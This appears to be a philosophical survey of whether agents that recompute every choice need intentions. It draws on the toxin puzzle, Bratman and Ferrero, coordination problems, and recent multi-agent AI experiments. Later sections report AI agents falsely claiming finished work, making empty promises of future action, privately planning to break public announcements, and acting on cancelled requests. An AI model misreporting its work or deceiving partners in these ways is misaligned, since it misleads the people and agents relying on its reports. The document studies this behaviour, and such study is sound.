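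$$\frac{50}{1} + \frac{50}{11} + \frac{50}{21} + \frac{50}{31} \approx 58.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{90}{2} + \frac{90}{12} + \frac{90}{22} + \frac{90}{32} \approx 59.4,$$

so it waits. The weak point is that taking the 50 today wouldn't force the agent to take it next time. But if it runs the same calculation on every occasion, it has good evidence that it will get the same result.

Whether AI systems have such preferences depends on how people build them. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards exponentially, which would keep the system's ranking of options fixed over time. But a trained system might not discount rewards in exactly that way, and a language model trained on human writing might imitate human impatience. An assistant that acts for a person with changing preferences may also change its plans whenever the person's preferences change.

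A limited planning horizon can cause reversals too. A controller that plans 24 hours ahead ignores anything later, so it ranks a reward of 50 in 20 hours above a reward of 90 in 30 hours. Once both rewards fall within its 24 hours, it ranks the 90 higher. If it has already paid to secure the 50, that money is wasted.

### The toxin puzzle

An agent can do badly by recomputing its choices even if its preferences are complete and never change. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. The money will be in her account before she is due to drink, and she can keep it even if she changes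 her mind and doesn't drink.

She would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking can't affect that. She will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She knows this at midnight, so it seems she can't intend to drink. She also can't intend to drink while planning to change her mind tomorrow, because anyone with that plan doesn't really intend to drink.

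Kavka rules out the obvious tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. She could promise herself to drink, but this would help only if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises. Kavka concludes that reasons for action constrain our intentions much as evidence constrains our beliefs.

McClennen, who defends resolute choice, uses a modified version that Bratman discusses. In it, the scanner also tests whether she has the capacity to carry out her plan, which she lacks if she will later reconsider and abandon it. A recomputing agent fails this test. If avoiding the illness is worth $10,000 to it, it misses a net gain of $990,000 because it will correctly conclude the next afternoon that it should abandon the plan. Such a scanner is fairly realistic for a computer program, since an inspector could run a copy of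 the program on the afternoon's choice and see what it does.

### The case for resolute choice

McClennen thinks the agent should form the intention, take the money and then drink. He compares the agent at midnight and the same agent the next afternoon to two parties who have to coordinate. At midnight she benefits from being someone who will drink, but by the afternoon she would do better not to. A policy of sticking to such plans solves the problem, and both can expect to gain from it. Bratman justifies habits of not reconsidering by their long-run benefits, including coordination, so McClennen argues that Bratman's own framework supports drinking the toxin.

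Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also defends the intention by appealing to its expected outcome. On his account, she has only two options at midnight. She can intend to do what will be worse for her the next afternoon, or intend to do what will be better for her then and lose the money. The first option leaves her better off overall.

More ordinary offers can have the same structure. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) imagines that someone offers you $30 now if you will mow his lawn for the ten weeks he is away. It seems a rational person could sincerely agree and then mow the lawn, even though she would already have the money. Mintoff quotes a test for such cases from the philosopher David Gauthier, which is that you should keep a commitment as long as keeping it leaves you better off than never having made it. Getting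 $1 million and a day's illness is better than getting neither, so by this test you should drink the toxin. If a chemist found out in the morning that the toxin was deadly, you should pour it away.

Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, makes the point more strongly with a version without the toxin. The billionaire pays the $1 million if, the night before, the agent intends to hand back $1 of it. Once it has the money, an agent that considers only future consequences is better off keeping the dollar. So it can't form the intention, and it misses out on $999,999. Fumagalli finds it absurd to say that no rational agent could form this intention.

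The example shows how much an agent can lose by considering only the future, but it doesn't show how such an agent could do anything else. Once the money has arrived, the dollar is a pure loss, just as the illness was. Fumagalli accepts part of this. He rejects McClennen's and Gauthier's view that forming such an intention is always rational, and says that whether it is rational depends on how much control the agent has over its intentions.

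People may have some of this control because they don't constantly deliberate. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) tries to explain how someone can rationally follow through on an intention when she would have changed her mind if she had thought again. Part of his answer is that she forms the intention expecting her later self to be "swept along". A recomputing agent can't expect this, because it thinks again at every step.

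### Bratman's charge of habit worship

Bratman thinks that a reasonable person would reconsider in the afternoon and not drink the toxin. He bases this on an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Suppose that you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and that breaking it would now do more good than keeping it. If you keep it only because promise-keeping generally has good consequences, Smart would accuse you of "superstitious rule-worship", because you accepted the rule for its consequences but ignore them when they favour breaking it.

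Bratman says drinking the toxin would be "habit worship" in the same sense. The person adopted her policy of sticking to plans because it helps her get what she wants, and she can see that sticking to this plan will bring her nothing but a day of illness. He therefore leaves obvious cases like this one out of his defence of such habits.

McClennen's side can answer that the two cases differ. Breaking the promise on the island does more good overall, even counting what the promise has already achieved. The person with the toxin, however, has already received the $1 million only because she is someone who will drink it and become ill. Bratman would reply that her choice can no longer affect whether she gets the money. They disagree about whether a choice should be judged only by what it can still bring about, and the puzzle doesn't settle that question.

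Nearly every case is obvious to an agent that deliberates effortlessly, so the agent would keep to the plan and earn the $1 million only if it had an unrestricted policy, one that applies even in obvious cases.

### Could a machine endorse such a policy?

Bratman's conjecture that a designer may build an unrestricted policy into a machine depends on the designer having to justify only the machine's rules. Smart's objection applies to someone who justifies both her rules and her individual acts by their consequences. If McClennen is right about the toxin puzzle, the rules a designer can justify may include a policy of resolute choice.

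This division of labour is less clear when the machine can reflect on its own policy. A language model can read its instructions and discuss whether following them makes sense in a particular case. If such a machine judges its acts by their future effects, and its conclusions can change what it does, it won't drink the toxin. The scanner will detect this at midnight, and the designer's policy will earn nothing.

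The designer could stop the machine from acting on those conclusions. This would earn the money, but it would give the machine the conflicting views that Bratman wanted people to avoid. It would judge that the policy was justified by its consequences and also that the consequences were overwhelmingly against following it this time. It may not even intend to drink. Mintoff discusses the idea that a person could make a decision irrevocable by sheer will, as if she handcuffed herself to the stove so that she couldn't answer the door. He objects that being unable to do otherwise is not the same as intending what one does, since a person in handcuffs may be struggling to get free.

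The designer could also change what the machine values, giving it the pride in keeping promises to itself that Kavka's character lacks. If the machine counts breaking a plan as a loss of more than $10,000, drinking is the better choice even in the afternoon, and the machine will still choose it after reconsidering. But it will then also accept losses of up to that amount to keep plans that no longer do any good.

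A more precise solution is to build in a different standard for judging acts, such as Gauthier's test. In the afternoon, the machine would compare carrying out the plan, which leaves it $990,000 better off, with never having made the plan, and it would drink. If it used the same test to decide whether to switch to a standard based only on future outcomes, it would keep Gauthier's, because a machine that was going to switch in the afternoon would have failed the scan and received nothing. Bratman could still say that the standard is mistaken. But the machine would not be guilty of habit worship, since it would justify its policy and its acts by the same standard.

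Bratman's contrast between people and machines seems to depend on how much control an agent has over its later choices. A designer can decide how a machine will judge its options tomorrow, while a person can't rewrite her own standards before midnight. A machine that could change its own code would be in the designer's position. Even if it considered only the future, it would have a reason at 11 p.m. to give itself a standard that would make it drink, because it could still win the $1 million.

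The machine might not need an intention for this. Under its new standard, it could ask at every step which policy would have been best for it to have before the scan. It could then recompute its choice every second, give no weight to having decided anything at midnight, and still conclude each time that it should drink. Kavka's scanner might detect no intention in such a machine, but the machine would pass McClennen's test of whether it would go through with the plan.

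## Coordinating with other agents

Someone who agrees to meet an agent for lunch has only its past behaviour to go by when she decides whether to cross town, unlike the billionaire in the toxin puzzle, who has a scanner that reveals how an agent will choose. Bratman expects this reliance on reputation to put social pressure on people to hold their intentions more firmly. An agent's speed at reconsidering doesn't help its partners work out what it will do.

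### Choosing the same door

Suppose two agents face two equally good doors. Each round, they choose at the same time without talking, and they succeed once they have chosen the same door three rounds in a row. Each agent's best choice depends on which door the other will choose. That depends on what the other expects, which neither agent can learn by studying the doors.

If both choose at random every round, they match half the time, so any given run of three rounds succeeds with probability $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. If both keep to the first door on which they match, they need two rounds on average to find a match, and two more rounds complete the run. Other habits give other results:

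| How the agents choose | Chance that the first three rounds all match | Average rounds needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both at random every round | 1/8 | 14 |
| Both at random until they match, then the same door again | 1/2 | 4 |
| One always opens the same door, the other copies its last choice | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Each copies the other's last choice | 1/2 | 3 if they match at once, otherwise they never succeed |
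| Both always open the left door | 1 | 3 |

(The 14 comes from adding one match at a time. If a run of $k$ matches takes $R_k$ rounds on average, the next round either extends it or sends the agents back to the start, so $R_{k+1} = R_k + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{k+1}$. This gives 2, 6 and then 14.)

When two agents are trying to choose the same door and each copies the other's last choice, a mismatch in the first round makes them swap doors forever, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Each is adapting sensibly to what it has just seen. They would end up at the same door if one of them kept its choice while the other copied it.

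A recomputing agent can still open the same door after a match if it takes the match as evidence that its partner will open that door again. But this is good evidence only if the partner also tends to repeat after a match. If the partner chooses at random, the agent has an even chance of matching in the next round whatever it does. So "repeat after a match" and "always choose at random" are both reasonable for an agent whose partner does the same, and the agent can't learn from further computation which of them its partner has adopted.

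Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, adds the state of the agents' coordination mechanism to the state of the decision problem. An agent can then work out the long-run value of a coordination problem and decide whether to take it on or avoid it.

For the doors, the only addition is whether the agents have matched yet. Suppose each match is worth 1, and the agents could instead do separate jobs worth 0.8 a round. If they have already matched, the doors are worth 1 a round. If they haven't, and $n$ rounds remain, the doors are worth $n - 1 + 2^{-n}$ on average. That is 2.1 for three rounds, less than the 2.4 from separate jobs, but 9.0 for ten rounds, more than the 8 from separate jobs. So agents who haven't matched should choose the doors only if enough rounds remain.

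An agent that uses this method is still a recomputing agent, because the earlier match affects its choice only through how its partner will respond to that match. But the method assumes that both agents use the same mechanism, and they have to settle on one somehow.

### Rules, messages and locks

The rule in the last row of the table needs no memory. If both agents follow the rule "open the left door", they can recompute every second and succeed every time. This works only if each expects the other to follow the rule and both mean the same door by "left". If they face each other from opposite sides of the wall, they fail in every round. A rule such as "use the machine with the shortest queue" can fail in the same way when two agents have slightly different information about the queues.

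A message could replace the rule, but messages can get lost. Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with two generals who will win only if they attack together. General A sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. He doesn't know whether the messenger got through, so he won't attack without a reply. General B replies, but he doesn't know whether his reply arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it, so he needs A to confirm, and so on.

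Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that if the generals never attack separately, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. As *Common knowledge revisited* explains, if messages might not arrive, no exchange of messages can create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without the messages. Generals who rule out any chance of attacking alone therefore never attack.

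Most teams can accept a small risk. Suppose one agent sends "left" and opens the left door, and 1% of messages go missing. If its partner hears nothing, it picks one of the two doors at random, so they still open the same door 99.5% of the time. Because the sender will open the left door whether or not it gets a reply, the partner only has to receive one message. Two agents who each wait for confirmation could wait forever. A sender that recomputes its choice will also act without a reply if it expects its partner to act on the message, but the partner will do so only if it expects the sender not to wait.

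Sending messages also has a cost. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, a system by Milind Tambe in which an agent compares this cost with the risk of acting without its team. If $\gamma$ is the probability that the team lacks a joint commitment, $C_{me}$ the penalty for going ahead without one, and $C_c$ the cost of a message, the agent sends the message when

$$\gamma\, C_{me} > C_c.$$

With a 10% risk and a penalty of 50, a message is worth sending if it costs less than 5.

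Engineers often avoid the problem with a lock, which lets only one program at a time change a file. A program that finds the file locked doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Or a central scheduler can tell every agent which door to open. Both methods work only if every agent respects the lock or scheduler and has an up-to-date view of it. If the scheduler itself recomputes every second, one agent may act on its latest order while another acts on the one before. A scheduler can prevent this by issuing orders for a fixed future time and not changing them once they are sent, but then it is keeping a plan for the team.

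### When each agent sees only part of the situation

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that all the agents in Boutilier's model have the same information. They study teams whose members share one reward but see different things, such as two robots that push a box together and can't constantly stop to talk.

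A single agent that sees the whole state can find the best policy in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. If it sees only part of the state, known exact methods may take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues prove that when two or more agents have partial views, any method will take exponential time on some problems. The worst cases most likely take *doubly* exponential time. For a problem of size 5, the exponential $2^n$ is 32, while the doubly exponential $2^{2^n}$ is about 4 billion.

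The proof uses a puzzle about a tiled floor. The environment shows each agent one position on the floor, and each agent names a tile for that position without knowing which position the other was shown. They lose if the two tiles couldn't both belong to one correctly laid floor, so they are safe only if both choose their tiles from the same plan for the whole floor.

Even if each agent could work out a correct floor instantly, they could lose without either making a mistake, because many floors may be correct. One agent might find a floor with red corners while the other finds one with blue corners. They can recompute every time if both search the possible floors in the same order and stop at the first correct one. Otherwise they have to agree on a floor beforehand and keep to it.

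These are worst cases. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier kinds of team problem, including some that its algorithms solve in polynomial time. It also shows that adding communication doesn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class it covers. But *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that if communication is free, the general problem becomes no harder in the worst case than that of one agent with a partial view. Its model also assumes that messages arrive instantly and correctly, so the team can share every observation and plan as if it were a single agent, which is rarely possible in practice.

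Pynadath and Tambe also ask what intentions contribute to a team. Theories of *joint intentions* require members to commit themselves to a shared goal and to make sure that they all know when it is achieved or abandoned. Pynadath and Tambe value such commitments only as means to better performance, and compare two systems based on them with the best possible policy. One of them, STEAM, sent unnecessary messages in many kinds of task. Pynadath and Tambe's new algorithm performed better but needed more computation. On this evidence, joint intentions are partly a way for a team to save computation, and a team with more computing power could do better with a finer calculation. But Pynadath and Tambe assume that all members want what is best for the team and have the same model of the task, so their agents never have to account for the chance that a partner will break its word.

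### Copies of one model

Two copies of the same program seem able to coordinate easily, because each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. If the program is deterministic and both copies receive identical input, they open the same door every round without any rule, message or intention.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies can differ even with identical input. If two copies each open the left door 90% of the time and the right door otherwise, they match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and they match three times in a row with probability 0.55. A copy with this information about itself would coordinate better by opening the left door every time.

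Coordination is harder when copies of an AI system have different inputs, because one copy can't simulate another's choice without knowing what the other has seen. Some tasks also require copies to make different choices. If two copies should work on different files, identical reasoning from identical input will lead both to the same file.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of coding agents, mostly two copies of the same model, on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible but required changes to overlapping or related code. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the agents' changes and ran the tests for both features.

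Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded in about 25% of tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Agents that could send messages did not succeed significantly more often, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging. Messaging did reduce conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but they sometimes failed to discuss what the code should do, and the merged program then failed its tests.

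Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the main cause of each. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code did not contain the check, which the other agent had relied on.

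Nothing in this example suggests that the agent reconsidered its promise. It reported work that wasn't there, and a firmer intention wouldn't have helped if it mistakenly believed the work was done. Its partner couldn't check the report because it had no access to the agent's copy of the code. The single agent could see all its own changes, and some of its advantage probably came from that rather than from greater reliability. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should exchange things their partners can check, such as exact code signatures and insertion points. Current models may work better in pairs than those of 2025, but if they worked in separate copies of the code, they would still have to act on claims they can't check.

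### When is a promise an intention?

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways researchers on multi-agent systems have used the word "commitment". In early work, it meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions. In later work, it meant a relation in which one agent owes another an action once some condition holds. An agent can be in this relation without intending anything. Suppose a recomputing agent has told its partner that it will open the left door. It will then open that door because its partner is on the way there. If it learns that its partner never got the message and has gone home, the announcement no longer affects its choice. An agent that had formed an intention might open the left door anyway.

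An AI system may announce an action without intending to do it or having set anything up to make it happen. A chatbot that promises to send a reminder tomorrow can't keep its promise if it runs only when the user writes. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. They gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. When four smaller open models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies contained an empty promise or a false claim to have done the task. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4%.

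Some versions of the test included a scheduling tool. Tang and colleagues count a promise as "anchored" if the model calls a suitable tool in the same turn. Every model still made some unanchored promises. An anchored reminder is part of the shared state, so the scheduler will start the agent at the right time even if nothing in the model has persisted overnight.

The person who relies on a promise also needs the agent to know when the promise no longer applies. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed six models in scripted workplace chats. A colleague, say Alice, had asked the assistant to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when an agenda was final, and the chat already included the assistant's promise to do it. Alice cancelled the request in some versions, and someone else did in others, before the condition was met. Only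 Alice, or someone she had named for the purpose, could release the assistant from its promise.

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but it dropped the promise in 83% of runs when another colleague of equal rank told it to. When Wei and colleagues added a paragraph on who may cancel requests, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never gave up a promise without checking with Alice. The paragraph did not stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises. A ledger in which the assistant recorded its promises and what had become of them stopped this error in four of the five models tested with it.

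Reliability here differs from the stability of Bratman's intentions. A person may reconsider her own intention if dropping it would obviously be better, but a promise to Alice stays in force until she or someone she has authorised releases the assistant, and then ends at once. An assistant can recompute its choice at every turn and still meet this standard, if it reads the ledger and follows the rule. The rule gives weight to what the assistant told Alice in the past, but none to a private decision to book the room.

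### The price of being known to reconsider

The two agents at the doors want the same thing, but a lunch partner may have different interests. In that case, an agent can end up worse off by reconsidering, even if each change of mind brings it a small gain.

Suppose an agent values lunch with a colleague at 10, and 70% of the time something worth 11 comes up at the last minute. The colleague also values the lunch at 10 but loses 4 by making the trip, so she will agree only if the agent turns up more than 40% of the time. An agent that switches whenever something better comes up will turn up 30% of the time. If she knows this, she won't agree to meet, and the agent gets an average of $0.7 \times 11 = 7.7$. If she knew that it always kept its appointments, she would agree and it would get 10.

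A recomputing agent can avoid this loss when there will be more lunches. It gains 1 by breaking today's appointment, but if she then never agrees to meet again, it loses 2.3 on each later occasion. It should therefore keep the appointment if it expects even one more lunch. This works only if she notices whether the agent turns up, and it fails if both know which lunch will be the last. The agent then has no reason to turn up for the last lunch, so she refuses that one. That removes the agent's reason to turn up for the one before, and so on back to the first. For a one-off appointment, the agent needs another way to assure her, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it doesn't come, or an intention that she can detect.

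Threats have a similar structure. Suppose two agents share a computing budget, and the first threatens to cancel their joint project if the second takes more than its share. The first would lose 3 from the overuse, and both would then lose 5 if the project were cancelled. If the first agent reconsiders after the overuse, it won't cancel, since that would only add to its loss. The second can foresee this and ignore the threat. If the first were known to carry out its threats, it would deter the overuse and lose nothing. But if the second overused the budget by mistake, the first would still cancel and lose 8 instead of 3.

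An agent known to reconsider every choice is also a better target for threats, because it will give in to any credible threat when giving in would leave it better off than resisting. A designer might still prefer this to building agents that carry out threats, since an agent that threatens successfully gains at the other's expense, while both lunch partners gain from keeping their appointment.

Two sets of experiments have tested whether language models do what they announce when they could gain by doing something else. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six games, each played once. In one, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so anyone who orders an expensive meal passes most of the cost to the others. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases. To give every model the same opportunities, however, the researchers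 had chosen the announcements, so the models were not going back on anything they had decided. Most of their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

In a later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly, and then acted after seeing all the announcements. When all five agents used the same model, how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the restaurant game, but 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in the lowest-effort game, where an agent that works less than it announced can lower its own reward along with everyone else's and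 so has less reason to mislead the others.

Few of these broken announcements look like changes of mind. In the games where models broke them most often, the agents had already planned over 90% of the breaches privately. They kept to their plans but misled the others about them, so holding intentions more firmly would not have made them more trustworthy. By contrast, in a game where everyone suffers unless one player volunteers to take a loss, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches, which suggests that it usually changed course after hearing what the others announced. Each announcement concerned an action moments away, so the games don't test how well these models keep a commitment over days.

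The agents sometimes became more honest with experience. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% in later rounds. The agents may have learned that misleading each other didn't help them, though Shi and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the wording of the prompts.

Broken announcements sometimes did no harm. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the restaurant game by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Because all five copies did this, they ended up better off than the GPT-5.2 group, whose members all ordered expensive meals. A reliably false announcement can be as useful for predicting an action as a true one, at least for partners who know the pattern. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others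 treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in reward appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

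## Whether long projects require intentions even when deliberation is free

Intentions help an agent save effort and coordinate with others, but an agent that could do both without intentions wouldn't need them for those purposes. Some philosophers think an agent without intentions couldn't take part in certain activities at all, such as holding a conversation or building a cathedral, so it would need them even if deliberation were free. Others think intentions never had any special authority, even over people who find deliberation slow and tiring.

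### Activities whose parts fit together

Ferrero (2008) argues in *What good is a diachronic will?* that the ability to form intentions is valuable mainly because it makes new kinds of activity possible. He begins with agents who can reach an outcome without this ability. One of them, like a bacterium in a sugar solution, always moves towards the highest concentration of glucose nearby. She reaches the source if it stays put, but she never aims to reach it.

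A driver compares two highways to the same city and chooses one. She considers the whole journey when she chooses, but once she is on the highway she only has to follow the traffic and stay in her lane. She would arrive even if she forgot why she chose it.

Each stone in an arch has a place in the design, and if the builders stop before they put in the keystone, the arch collapses. The glucose climber, by contrast, keeps its progress if it stops halfway. Ferrero says that an activity has *internal unity* if the agent takes each step because of its place in the whole, keeps the whole in view throughout, and carries on because she still finds the activity worthwhile on its original merits, not because her earlier self tricked or bribed her into continuing.

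Ferrero's main example is conversation. A remark should answer the last objection and also fit what the speaker said ten minutes ago. He adapts a thought experiment by the psychologist William James in which twelve speakers take turns saying one sentence each of a twelve-sentence paragraph. None of them is discussing the subject of the paragraph. If the whole makes sense, it is because somebody composed it beforehand. Someone who reads a lecture aloud is in much the same position, since she only has to respond to the next line.

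Storing a plan is therefore not enough for internal unity. A robot that carries out a building schedule line by line is like the driver in her lane. But Ferrero allows that even a "hyperdecided" agent, who has planned for every contingency, can take part in a unified activity, but only if she treats the plan as work she has delegated to her earlier self and doesn't follow it blindly.

Suppose a recomputing agent is building a cathedral. Before it lays each stone, it examines the drawings, the walls and the remaining money, and works out the best way to finish. Unlike the glucose climber, it chooses each stone according to the roof that the wall will one day support. It also keeps considering the whole project, unlike the driver. It may even do this better than a human mason, who can lay stones for weeks without thinking about the roof.

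Ferrero also requires the agent to be able to count on its later self to continue. Suppose an arch takes ten stages of work, each requiring 1 unit of effort, and is worth 15 units when finished and nothing before that. An agent that is sure to continue gains 5 units. If it has a 5% chance of giving up for no good reason after each of the first nine stages, it can expect to gain only about 1.4. If the chance is 10%, it can expect to lose about 0.7 and shouldn't start. An intention could make the agent more likely to finish. But the agent could also be confident of finishing because it expects the reasons for building the arch to remain and expects to recognise them.

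### Carrying on for the same reasons

Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, describes a very similar agent, a philosopher who wants to spill some ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate her main point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment, or hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink. The pill would bypass her judgement, and the threat would give her a reason unrelated to the lecture. If she simply decides to spill the ink and later acts on that decision, she still chooses at the time, and for her original reasons.

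Ferrero then supposes all the reasons for spilling the ink are immediately clear to the lecturer whenever she considers the question. She reaches the same conclusion tonight, at breakfast and in the lecture hall, and none of these conclusions influences the next. Yet Ferrero says she is settled on spilling the ink, because she can expect to reach the same conclusion again and can prepare for it. He treats this as the ideal form of acting over time. Memory and stored decisions help people come close to it, since they can't go through all their reasons every time.

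So a recomputing agent can meet Ferrero's conditions without having a commitment that it normally doesn't reconsider. Ferrero might still say it has intentions, since he uses the word more broadly. He admits that such an agent could change its mind arbitrarily, but he thinks any agent that stays in control of its own conduct runs this risk.

A recomputing agent would fail his test if it considered only the future and so saw a project as starting afresh at every moment. He discusses such agents in a footnote to the 2008 paper. Ignoring the past hardly matters when building a cathedral, because the existing walls affect what the agent can do next. It matters more when playing a piece of music, where a closing phrase may be right because of how the piece began. To play it well, the agent would need to have a record of the opening and value the performance as a whole. It could still be a recomputing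 agent, because the record would contain what it had played, not what it had decided to play.

Ferrero says that people need unified activities to build cathedrals or prove theorems because they live in time, have limited powers and can't grasp complicated truths at a glance. Faster computation might remove the last of these limits. A machine might find a proof in a second, but it would still have to lay stones one at a time and wait for the mortar to dry. In a conversation, it would have to wait for the other person's reply. So it would still need unified activities, but it wouldn't need to store its decisions along the way.

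### Using an earlier self's work

In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) explains why people who can't review everything may rely on past decisions. The later self uses the result of the earlier self's deliberation. Ferrero borrows Joseph Raz's idea of an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason to disregard other reasons. Suppose a hiker studies the map and the forecast in the evening and chooses the valley path over the ridge. At dawn she takes it without comparing the two again.

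Her decision has this authority only if she was thinking clearly when she made it and judged the options by the values she has now. She must also expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated again under equally good conditions, and her conditions for deliberating must not have improved in a way that matters. If she is too cold and tired to think at dawn, she has even more reason to rely on the decision, but if she meets a ranger with a much better forecast, it loses that authority and she should think again.

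An agent that can deliberate freely, using all its old evidence and any new evidence, has little use for its past decisions. Ferrero accepts this and says that agents who always deliberate under perfect conditions could do without decisions about the future altogether. He says they could still take on long projects and coordinate their present and later actions, and would do so better than people can.

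However, good conditions include information as well as computing power. The coding agent has lost its test results, so on Ferrero's account its note to use library B keeps its authority, however fast the agent computes, until it can recover the results or run the tests again.

Ferrero doesn't extend this authority to arbitrary choices. Suppose he can drive to a party by either of two equally good routes and has offered a friend a lift. Choosing a route in his head gives him no reason to take it. Once he has told his friend to wait along one route, he has a reason to take it, but the reason is that his friend will be there. A recomputing agent would respond to this reason too.

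### Governing oneself over time

Bratman's later defence of intentions sets a standard that is harder for a recomputing agent to meet. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) argues that pragmatic reasons don't fully explain why a person should keep her plans consistent and stable in a particular case. He adds that doing so is part of what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) distinguishes governing oneself over time from merely controlling one's future conduct. Ulysses controls his future conduct by having himself tied to the mast, but he isn't governing himself while the sirens sing. Governing oneself over time requires acting from one's own coherent point of view at each relevant moment, and the moments must also be connected in the right way.

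Bratman returns to Sartre's student. If the student decides to stay with his mother and later leaves to join the Free French, he acts on something he values both times. Neither value outweighs the other, so he may govern himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks the student governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

One argument that the connection runs through plans is that intentions serve to settle questions. Bratman finds this inconclusive, because a critic could reply that an intention settles a question only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour one side, and the student doesn't think they do.

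He therefore compares one person's actions at different times with the actions of people who do something together. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts his movements to the other's. Similarly, when a person decides how she will answer a difficult question at an interview that evening, she expects her intention to last until then and intends to answer by acting on it. During the interview, she does what she decided and fills in the details to fit.

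The comparison is only partial, since the later self can't influence the earlier one. Bratman rejects McClennen's idea of a bargain between the two selves for a similar reason: the earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

A recomputing agent lacks these connections even if it never changes course. It might give the planned answer at the interview, but it would have given the same answer if it had never considered the question beforehand. For Ferrero, it can be enough that the agent responds to the same reasons throughout, whereas on Bratman's model the later action has to carry out the earlier plan.

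Bratman's argument from self-governance doesn't depend on deliberation being slow, since the student could think forever without finding that one option was better. But it assumes an agent that can already plan and govern itself over time, so it may not give a recomputing agent a reason to want self-governance. Bratman says in a note to *Rational Planning Agency* that he is not arguing for adding a new basic capacity. The travel program's purpose is to get its passenger home, and that purpose gives it no reason to acquire the capacity for self-governance for its own sake.

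A designer could make the program value continuity with its earlier plans, but then it would no longer be a recomputing agent. So Bratman's argument may persuade people, who already plan and care about running their own lives, without giving every possible agent a reason to become like them.

### Wanting to know what one will do

As Ferrero describes the philosopher J. David Velleman's view, an intention is a belief about what one is going to do. People want to understand themselves, and they satisfy this desire by doing what they expected to do. The belief therefore tips the balance towards an action they already had some motive to perform.

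Suppose an agent predicts on Friday that it will fly home on Sunday, but by Sunday the train has become slightly more attractive. The agent will still fly if it cares enough about doing what it predicted, but an agent that recomputes its choice without this desire will take the train. The second agent may still have known itself quite well, since on Friday it could have predicted that it would fly unless the train became more attractive.

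This argument doesn't depend on slow deliberation either. It depends on whether the agent desires self-knowledge and whether making its predictions come true satisfies that desire. An agent that only wants accurate predictions can change the prediction instead of the action. Ferrero adds that Velleman's mechanism could also work in a much simpler agent that saw itself as only climbing a glucose gradient. The mechanism therefore doesn't explain what is special about activities with internal unity.

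### Do intentions create requirements of their own?

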